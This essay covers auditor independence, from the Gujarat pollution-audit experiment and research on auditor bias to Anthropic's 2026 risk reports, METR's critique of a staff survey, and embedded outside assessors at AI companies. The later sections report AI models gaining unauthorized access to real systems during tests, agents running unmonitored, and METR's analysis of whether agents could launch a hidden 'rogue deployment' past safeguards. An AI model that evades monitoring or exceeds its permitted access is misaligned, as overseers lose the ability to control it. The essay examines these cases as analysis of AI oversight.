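Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the control plants. The auditors there had no warning, and the results had no effect on their pay. In choosing these plants, Duflo and colleagues favored those whose auditors also worked under the new rules, so the figures may not exactly represent the whole control group.

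### Bunching just below the limit

The legal limit for particulates (fine dust and droplets in chimney gas) was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors reported that 7% of the control plants exceeded it, but 59% did in the back-checks. The auditors also reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of the plants, compared with 19% in the back-checks.

The back-checks were spread widely on both sides of the limit, so honest reporting doesn't explain the bunching. Honest reports could bunch just below the limit if plants cleaned their emissions only enough to comply, or if a regulator friendly to industry set the limit at a level that most plants could barely meet, but the back-checks would then have bunched there too.

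Another innocent explanation, that plants behaved better on audit days, cannot account for much of the gap. Plants knew the dates in advance and could have turned on their filters or run their boilers less. But plants under the new rules also knew the dates, and their auditors found far more violations.

The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, so the false reports hid good performance as well as bad. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an auditor has to take a proper measurement to document a very low reading, whereas making up a figure just inside the limit takes no work and attracts little attention.

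A regulator can see from bunching that something is wrong before anyone repeats a measurement, but only with many reports judged against the same limit. The regulator cannot use it to identify which reports are false, since some plants really do fall just below the limit, and would also miss an auditor who invents figures well below it.

### Effects on reports and on pollution

In the control group, 56% of back-check readings across all pollutants were within the legal limits, and the share in the auditors' reports was 29 percentage points higher. The new rules cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with auditors placing 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

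In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two sets and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit under the new rules. Honest firms being more likely to join the scheme cannot explain this difference. The extra income alone cannot explain it either, since a firm could have spent it on better work at all its plants.

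Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of control plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. These were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was less than half the limit.

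The size of the reduction depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine. In a later summary for policymakers, they report a 28% overall reduction in pollution and say that Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

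### Which changes mattered

Every plant under the new rules got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show what each measure would have done alone. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the measures separately, and they expected some of them to fail on their own. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one even if a central pool paid the fee. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and go on inventing readings.

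The accuracy payments started a year later, which provides some separate evidence of their effect. Reported pollution under the new rules had fallen during the first year, probably because plants were cleaning up. When the payments began, it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. This suggests that the payments made auditors more candid, but Duflo and colleagues did not choose at random who received them. They had also just shown the auditors how their first-year readings would have scored, and this feedback may have affected the readings too. No one had back-checked the control plants in the first year, so the researchers had to infer that higher readings were more accurate.

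Laboratory experiments can separate the effects of choosing and paying the auditor more cleanly. In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés had participants play auditors who saw imperfect evidence about matters such as a supplier's treatment of its workers. Participants were more lenient when the supplier both chose and paid them, especially if the evidence looked bad, but not when the supplier only paid them. If this holds in real audits, companies could keep paying for their audits as long as someone else picked the auditor.

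In simulated markets, Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley (2018), in *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, had an independent third party hire auditors instead of managers. The third party chose auditors at random and told them they were working for the investors. Audit quality rose, and it rose further when the third party took past accuracy into account. The further rise supports the idea that independent selection works better when accuracy is also rewarded, as the second year in Gujarat also suggests.

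### Do auditors know they are biased?

Auditors who invent a reading know that it is false, but a group of psychologists and accounting researchers argues that auditors more often believe their own favorable conclusions. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, a 1997 paper by Max Bazerman and two co-authors, made an early version of this argument. After the Enron scandal, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) developed it under the name "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*.

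In one hypothetical account, an auditor slides into fraud over four years. In the first year, the auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass. In the second, objecting to something slightly worse would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are both hiding what they have done. The auditor also answers to a client whose wishes are obvious, and accountability tends to make judgment worse when people know what their audience wants.

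If this is right, harsher punishment will do less than its supporters expect, because the people who sign see nothing wrong. It would have changed little on the Nimrod for the same reason. Moore and colleagues criticized the Sarbanes-Oxley Act for trying to blame individual executives while doing little about the structure of auditing. They also thought it was a mistake to look for emails proving corruption, since an auditor with an unconscious bias has no corrupt intention to write down.

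*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether auditors' judgments depend on who hires them. In the study, 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms judged five ambiguous cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The difference is modest, but no real client was putting pressure on the auditors. They were probably also guarding against bias, because all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron, and the consent form mentioned "bias".

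A second experiment tested whether the bias extended to private judgments. The 112 participants, who were not professional auditors, worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated the company's value and earned a bonus if they came within $3 million of a figure set by eight professors. The professors' figure was $14 million, while sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents admitted to some bias but greatly underestimated it.

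The bias persisted among agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from favoring their clients. How the agents were rewarded did not significantly affect their private estimates, but with 56 agents divided among six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The agents had also just represented one side in a negotiation, whereas an auditor is supposed to be impartial from the start. The experiment is therefore good evidence that advocates come to believe their own case, but weaker evidence about auditors.

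Pensamiento and Valdés, by contrast, found that lenient auditors were no more likely than the others to believe that the supplier behaved well. The lenient auditors seem to have been returning a favor to the firm that chose them. The misreporting in Gujarat also looks more like a knowing act than sincere bias, since auditors could hardly have been unaware that they had skipped measurements. Sincere bias seems more likely when an auditor has to judge something ambiguous, such as the value of a company or the strength of a safety argument, than when the auditor reads a number off an instrument.

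### The case for existing practice

Defenders of client-paid auditing argue that auditors have too much to lose from a false report. An audit firm's business depends on its credibility, so a scandal can cost it far more than a single client pays. Investors can sue, and professional rules forbid auditors to misstate facts.

Duflo and colleagues found signs that more accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge more, which gives the argument from reputation some support. But reputation did not keep most reports there honest. Large firms might be more careful because no single client matters much to them, but Moore and colleagues (2006) found the research on firm size inconclusive. They also pointed out that a partner's career can depend on one client even if the firm's survival does not. Arthur Andersen had an internal group to uphold its standards, but senior management overruled the group's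 recommendations on Enron.

Lawsuits come late and only in the worst cases, but an auditor who refuses to sign may lose the client at once. A US law passed in 1995 also reduced the threat of lawsuits by generally limiting an accounting firm's liability to its own share of the fault.

Professional rules have often dealt with conflicts of interest by requiring disclosure. In 2000 the SEC proposed banning auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients, but after heavy lobbying it settled for a weaker version. Its *Final Rule* restricted some services and made most public companies disclose what other services their auditor had provided. The rule took effect in February 2001, ten months before Enron collapsed. Disclosure may even do harm. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) cites earlier research suggesting that advisers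 who have disclosed a conflict feel freer to act on it.

Nelson (2006) replied in *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing* that Moore and colleagues had underestimated the post-Enron reforms, which changed the incentives of clients as well as auditors. Nelson wanted more research before any further reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) answered in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform.

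*The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence for the defenders. US inspectors had found deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined, a rate that the regulator's chair called "unacceptably high". Doxey and colleagues counted how often auditors' opinions turned out to be wrong and concluded that the opinions were extraordinarily accurate. They estimated the market value lost around the disclosure of serious accounting errors at about 0.025% of the market's average annual value. The high deficiency rate is compatible with accurate opinions because an auditor can do too little work and still reach the right answer.

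High accuracy is less impressive when most accounts are sound. If 3% of companies published seriously wrong accounts (an invented figure), an auditor who approved everything without looking would be right 97% of the time. Opinions that missed errors would also count as correct if the errors never came to light. But companies may keep honest accounts partly because they expect an audit, and the auditor's record does not capture that benefit. Doxey and colleagues provide good evidence that audit failures do little visible damage to the US stock market as a whole, but they do not show what auditors would report if someone other than the company chose them.

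### Assigned auditors outside Gujarat

South Korea's regulators have long assigned auditors to certain companies, and researchers disagree about the results. *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* (2009) links assigned auditors to lower discretionary accruals, the adjustments to reported profit that a company's ordinary business does not explain. Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, compared the same companies in periods with and without an assigned auditor and found no improvement in those adjustments, in the hours auditors worked or in how often auditors qualified their opinions.

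Under a broader rule introduced in 2019, a company chooses its auditor for six years, and the regulator then chooses for three. Kim and Kim associate the rule with better reporting in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*. *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, a Korean study of the rule's first three years, reports that audit quality fell on average but improved at companies that had kept the same auditor for six years or more.

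These results weaken the case for assignment on its own, but they do not contradict the Gujarat experiment. The Korean researchers had no back-checks, so they judged audit quality indirectly from the accounts. A newly assigned auditor also has to learn a company's books, while a new pollution auditor mainly needs to take samples. Assignment seems to have worked better in local government. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* studies a reform under which municipal auditors were assigned at random instead of chosen by local politicians, and reports larger budget surpluses and faster debt repayment.

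Moore and colleagues (2006) favored requiring companies to change audit firms periodically. However, Accounting & Compliance Alert's *Academic Report Questions Benefits of Auditor Term Limits* (2015) describes an experiment in which auditors challenged clients less when they had to rotate. The US House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to stop the audit regulator from requiring rotation. Brookings' *Keeping corporate managements honest* argues for making auditors answer to a committee of outside directors instead of management. Executives would then no longer choose who checks their figures, though their company still would.

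Korean companies' accounts may have improved before the assigned auditors arrived. According to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*, discretionary accruals at companies due for assignment fell from 0.016 in 2018 to zero in 2019, the year before assignment began. Companies argue that the prospect of a new auditor caused the change, regardless of who chose that auditor. If so, the expected successor served much like a back-check, because the outgoing auditor knew that someone else would soon examine the same books.

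## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and the survey behind one of them

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published two sets of estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, in risk reports dated February and August. Its own staff wrote the reports and chose the ratings. Nobody can compare an AI developer's estimates of this kind with thousands of outcomes, as researchers could compare the German banks' estimates with defaults, or repeat the measurements, as they could with the Gujarat auditors' readings.

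### What the policy requires and what a rating permits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework that the company revised four times between February and July, requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months. For each kind of catastrophe on its list, the company must describe how its models could contribute, what tests show about their abilities, which safeguards are running and how much risk remains. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

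Company experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and also decide, in light of it, what the company may build and release. In approving it, they therefore both vouch for the report and sign off on those decisions. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for separate internal reviewers, while the July version calls only for internal feedback. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose directors, normally see the report after it is approved. They must approve it themselves only if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers would create much of the risk anyway.

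The policy's section on risk reports has no scale for ratings, and a rating triggers nothing by itself. Formal consequences depend on whether the company judges that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The July version sets the threshold for automated research at a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or at a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI. Crossing it calls for stronger security and monitoring, and makes an outside review compulsory if the public report leaves out important information. If the company judges that a model has not crossed the threshold, it can therefore be spared both the extra safeguards and the outside review.

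In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic judged that no model had reached the threshold for automated research, so the extra safeguards did not apply. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from this source "very low", which in practice meant that it could continue as before. From its ratings in all four categories, it concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

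Anthropic reached the same result for sabotage, in which an AI model tampers with the systems or decisions of an organization that uses it, but its reasoning was different. It accepted that some of its models had crossed the sabotage threshold and judged its own argument for their safety strong enough.

### The February argument on automated research

A model that could do research without people might speed up work on weapons, or on AI itself, so much that it upset the balance of power between countries or escaped human control. Anthropic argued in three steps that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, posed very little risk of this kind:

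1. Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so.
2. AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, so the model could not automate those either.
3. A model that cannot fully automate research is very unlikely to cause this kind of catastrophe.

The evidence for the first step came from five sources, most of which were no longer informative. On a public test of software engineering, Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of the 45 hardest problems. It scored at or near the maximum on most of an internal set of machine-learning tasks. Researchers call such a test saturated because it can no longer measure improvement. On a second internal set, the model scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold below which the designer considered a model clearly weaker than an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought the pace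 had been steady, but had "low confidence" in this.

Anthropic published the score of 0.613, which counted against its conclusion, next to the limit it exceeded. At Brumadinho, by the SEC's account, the auditor's report used a lower limit instead. But exceeding the limit did not change Anthropic's conclusion either, because the company turned to the judgment of its staff. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) had admitted that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

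### Sixteen answers

The fifth source was a survey of 16 technical staff on whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Staff thought the model could not manage a week of loosely defined work on its own and lacked the context to set priorities.

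METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives a fuller account. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it worked under an agreement that let Anthropic block publication. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of what happened afterwards. The survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five of the 16 people had first chosen a different one. Anthropic contacted those five by direct message to clarify their answers. Anthropic had already disclosed this in the technical document released with the model, where it explained that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

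One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in the first version of its review. It suggested that Anthropic instead report that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one had not directly answered. METR dropped the point from its updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

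One answer in sixteen makes little difference to the estimate. It matters more that the word "none" leaves out the first answers of nearly a third of the group, which pointed to a higher risk.

### METR's verdict

METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the months people had spent using Opus 4.6 without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science.

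Much of this outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic approved its report in February. METR's agreement in May is good support for the rating, but it does not show that Anthropic had adequate grounds for it three months earlier. Months of uneventful public use also cannot inform the initial decision to release a model.

METR criticized the argument as well as the survey. It thought AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but that Anthropic should have argued for this explicitly. It also found a gap in the third step. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction, research would not be fully automated, but progress could still become dangerously fast.

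METR's own trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity led it to doubt that staff give well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on their work, especially when they have to guess how much more someone could get out of a model they have barely used. The sample was also small. The year before, Anthropic had surveyed 132 of its engineers for a different study, according to Shibu (2025) in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*.

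The survey's wording also suggested which answer was expected. Staff were told at the start that their answers were a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and the table with the crucial question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor issue and did not object to telling staff the survey's purpose. But accountability works best when people do not know what their audience wants to hear, and respondents could easily guess that here.

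### Why "under 50%" cannot support "very low"

Sixteen people would all choose the lowest answer whether each saw a 40% or a 0.1% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague. The survey results would be identical, although one estimate is 400 times the other. A bigger sample would not help, because a thousand people who all believed 40% would also choose the lowest answer. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

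It would also be wrong to multiply the answers as if they were sixteen separate chances, because all sixteen people were judging the same event with much the same information. Multiplying them would give a misleadingly reassuring figure of about 1 in 65,000 (half to the sixteenth power).

A model that can replace a junior researcher is not yet a catastrophe, so getting from the survey to the rating takes another step. If a catastrophe of this kind would first require such a model,

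P(catastrophe) = P(model can replace a junior researcher) × P(catastrophe if it can)

Suppose "very low" means less than 1 in 10,000. If the survey shows only that the first probability is below 50%, the second has to be below 1 in 5,000. This may well be true, since replacing a junior researcher is much easier than automating a whole field, as Anthropic pointed out. But then nearly all of the reassurance comes from the second probability, which the survey did not cover.

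### Asking again only after an unwelcome answer

METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than on a form. It rated this a minor issue. It had seen only summaries of the conversations but had no reason to expect that they had put strong pressure on anyone.

Following up only with people who gave one of the answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose that 4 of 16 people think the chance is 50% or more, the other 12 think it is lower, and a quarter of each group misread the question and choose the wrong answer. Six people then give the high answer, three of them by mistake. The organizers talk to these six and correct the three mistakes, but they never talk to the person who gave the low answer by mistake, so they report three high answers when the true number is four. This is closer than the original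 count of six, but every remaining error makes the model look less capable than people think it is.

Undecided people cause a similar bias. If they are equally likely to give either answer, asking only those who gave the high answer again will switch about half of them to the low answer, while equally undecided colleagues who gave the low answer are not asked again. This probably explains little of what happened at Anthropic. If the four people who did answer directly had chosen at random the second time, all four would have given the low answer only one time in sixteen. Anthropic's explanation, that some had misunderstood the question and others had changed their minds, fits better. But if several people misunderstood the question, some of the eleven who gave the low answer may have misunderstood it too, and METR describes follow-ups only with people whose answers implied more risk.

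The back-checks in Gujarat avoided this problem because the researchers randomly chose which readings to check. Anthropic could have contacted all 16 people, or a random few from each group. Instead, only the people with the unwelcome view had to explain themselves, as on the evening before Challenger's launch.

METR's review contains no evidence that fear of blame changed anyone's answer. Anthropic had a commercial reason to prefer the low answer, because crossing the threshold would have required expensive safeguards. But an honest team in a hurry could have designed the same survey, since it is natural to question answers that look odd and leave the rest alone.

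### The August report

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) dates the second report to August 14 and says it covers the period to July 15. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or acts in ways its developers would reject. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three of these incidents, which the company had disclosed on July 30. Its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, after a setup mistake connected them to the internet.

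The report defines misalignment risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned behavior after safeguards have done their work. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out its argument claim by claim. Anthropic divided the main part of the risk into three kinds of misalignment and broke each into three factors:

risk = P(misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

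It then argued in words that the factors were small:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Would safeguards stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

This is easier to check than the February argument, because a critic can accept one claim and dispute another. But the factors are not independent. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them misbehave undetected by its tests and monitors. If that is wrong, hidden misalignment becomes more likely and the safeguards become less effective. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail.

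To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that if models cannot hide misbehavior, the chance of severe hidden misalignment is 1 in 1,000 and safeguards miss 10% of the harm. If models can hide it, the figures are 1 in 10 and 90%. Multiplying the two factors gives 1 in 10,000 for the first case and 9 in 100 for the second. If the second case has a 5% chance of being true, the overall figure is about 1 in 220, and almost all of it comes from the case that Anthropic considers unlikely. Averaging each factor across the two cases before multiplying would give about 1 in 1,200, which understates the risk more than fivefold.

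Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported an overall risk rating of "very low", but that it had chosen "low" out of caution. thezvi objects that the overall risk cannot be lower than the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which is one part of it and which Anthropic had separately rated "low". thezvi would call the overall risk at least low and perhaps medium.

### Automated research in August

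Anthropic was less sure about automated research than it had been in February. Its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, and Axios reports that the company saw signs of acceleration. Anthropic had also built a stronger model, Model 2, for internal use. Thezvi reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a new test of whether a model can find the causes of past technical problems inside the company, while an earlier model, Mythos Preview, scored 54.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research staff. In February, Opus 4.6 had passed the limit on an older test without changing the company's conclusion, so the 85% threshold will constrain Anthropic only if it acts when a model reaches it.

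The company had also reworded the threshold. Under the February policy, a model was "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic explained in April that it had meant doubling the pace of progress itself, but that some readers could have taken the wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Staff in the February survey gave a median estimate that Opus 4.6 raised productivity by 100%, so by their estimate it had already reached the threshold on that looser reading.

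This looks less suspicious than the change of limit at Brumadinho. The original wording already referred to progress, and researchers can do twice as much work without making discoveries twice as fast. Anthropic also published the change and its reasons. But it made the clarification after it had the survey results, and the clarification settled the question in its favor. In August, according to Webull, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

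In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review of risk reports, but according to thezvi, it had not requested one for the August report. The third report is due by mid-February 2027 under the policy's schedule.

### Ratings in words

Anthropic has said its risk reports "quantify risk", but they rate it in words. This practice began with a trial report in October 2025, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from misaligned models. The February report used almost the same phrase. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of another safety document from "low" risk to "very low" to match the body of the text. By August, the rating in the risk reports was "low".

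The company evidently thought the difference between the two terms was worth a correction. But without a definition, no one outside the company can tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

Anthropic has not used the words consistently either. Its February report rates the risk from automated research "very low" in a table and "low for the time being" in the text, and the summary calls all four risks low. The August rating was "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this as staying at low, but going by the February table, it is an increase.

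Anthropic had a reasonable motive for avoiding numbers. In February it wrote that its staff "do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" for the dangers of automated research, and a single figure would have hidden that disagreement. A precise number can also be badly wrong, as the NASA managers' figure was. But the company could have published the range of its staff's estimates, which would have shown both how much they disagreed and how large they thought the risk was. A range would also leave the people who published it more open to criticism after an accident, because critics could compare it with what happened.

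### Unfavorable findings the company published

In August, Anthropic also reported serious mistakes of its own. The Next Web reports that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. In February, Anthropic had listed such filters among its safeguards and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". After it found the gap, it changed the February rating to "low". The original rating looks like an honest error, because the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* indicates that the company had not noticed that its safeguards were partly switched off.

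Anthropic disclosed other problems too, including agents that had run unmonitored despite having access to sensitive resources. It also described weaknesses in its monitoring, some of which a METR employee had found. thezvi had been skeptical of risk reports but came to think that Anthropic was revealing a lot it did not have to, assuming it was not leaving out the worst.

These disclosures count against the idea that the reports are written mainly to protect the company from liability. A company concerned only with avoiding blame would be unlikely to volunteer an eleven-month lapse in protection against biological weapons. But admitting a mistake can also protect a company, because it is then harder to accuse of hiding it. The lapse might have leaked, since at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report under the policy. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests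 AI models, had made public another cybersecurity incident involving an Anthropic model ten days before the report appeared.

A company can also be frank about the facts and still rate itself favorably. Neither of the two ratings that Anthropic raised went above "low". Outsiders can at least use the facts to reach their own conclusions, which readers of the stability declaration for the Brumadinho dam could not do.

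Disclosure also brought blame. On August 10, eleven days after Anthropic revealed the first three cybersecurity incidents, members of Congress asked about "potential negligence" in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). A follow-up from the same office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, such as whether anyone had warned it beforehand and whether there were other incidents. In September, Anthropic called its models' actions misaligned and released the transcript of one incident. The pressure may have led Anthropic to release more information, although it might have done so anyway. The company had found the three incidents by searching 141,006 old test runs. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to disclose, and Congress would have had less reason to write to it.

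## Outside assessors inside AI companies

Anthropic chose which old test runs to search and which findings to publish. Outsiders can check choices like these only if the company gives them access, and the terms of access changed quickly in 2026. Early in the year, METR reviewed risk documents written by Anthropic, which could have blocked publication of the reviews. By October, six METR employees were working inside Anthropic, which had given up its veto over their reports. In November, OpenAI announced that it would admit staff from four organizations. A fully embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing, staff-like access, and at least one of OpenAI's arrangements provides much less.

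### Reviews that the company could block

Most outside testers have not worked inside the companies whose models they test. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of deception, hacking and planning laboratory work, among other things. These testers see how a model responds to chosen tasks, but not what company staff have seen it do in training or daily use.

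In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before its release. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, so the tasks could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on past trends and on what it described as a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic.

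METR saw more when it reviewed Anthropic's risk documents. In the first review, in October 2025, it read redacted and unredacted drafts, then obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. In March 2026, it reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). For its review of the argument about automated research, METR had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

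Anthropic asked for no specific redactions in that review, although METR had concluded that the company's evidence was inadequate. This speaks well of Anthropic, but an unused veto can still influence a review. A reviewer who knows about the veto may leave out a criticism that could trigger it, and nobody else would know.

METR and Anthropic exchanged drafts during the 2025 review, and both revised their documents several times. Such revisions usually improve a risk report, but they can also remove the evidence that the first version was poor. In 2026, METR published its original review alongside the updated one and recommended the original to readers. If it had published only the update, readers would not have seen its complaint about the missing survey answer.

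### An assessor that writes its own case

A reviewer of a company's document starts from the risks and arguments the company chose to include. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR instead chose the question and wrote the argument itself. It asked whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

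Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful things the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive serious efforts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months.

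The assessment covered a fixed period, February 16 to March 16, and did not depend on a product launch. That matters because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. However, company staff know their own systems best, so an outsider who writes the whole argument may miss a hazard that an engineer would have mentioned.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits in response. But any company could leave the project without explanation until it had approved the use of its information. Suppose five companies join such a project, the assessor finds serious problems at two, and those two leave. The published report would then describe only the three companies without serious problems. METR's report names four large companies, and readers would probably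 notice if one that size were missing, but they could not tell whether it had withdrawn or never joined.

METR was unusually frank about its dependence on strong working relationships with the companies, which it said affected both the project's rules and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out such claims is normally good editing, but it creates a bias if flattering claims do not have to pass the same test, and METR did not say whether they did. METR stands by its conclusions, but its account shows that an assessor's need for future access can affect a report even when the company has no veto.

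### Six METR employees at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The first team started in October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team's six members can publish their findings without a company veto. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

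Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about the company's models would help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see this material and then give the public their evidence and conclusions. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with several other organizations.

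The new terms were soon tested when METR published an assessment on November 5 of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on it, and it used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

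Anthropic removed a great deal from the November assessment, which it could not block, after removing nothing from the earlier review, which it could have blocked. METR had seen far more secret material by November, so there was more to remove, and the difference does not mean that Anthropic's conduct got worse. But readers of the November assessment have to take more on trust. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have interpreted it differently.

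Redactions made in good faith could also bias the published evidence. The facts most useful to a rival would be how Anthropic had sped up its research, and these would also be strong evidence that AI research was accelerating. If a company removes them for purely commercial reasons, the remaining evidence may still make the acceleration look smaller than it is. METR is free to state its conclusions, which limits this bias because METR reached them after seeing everything the company later removed.

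### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's commitment. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors.

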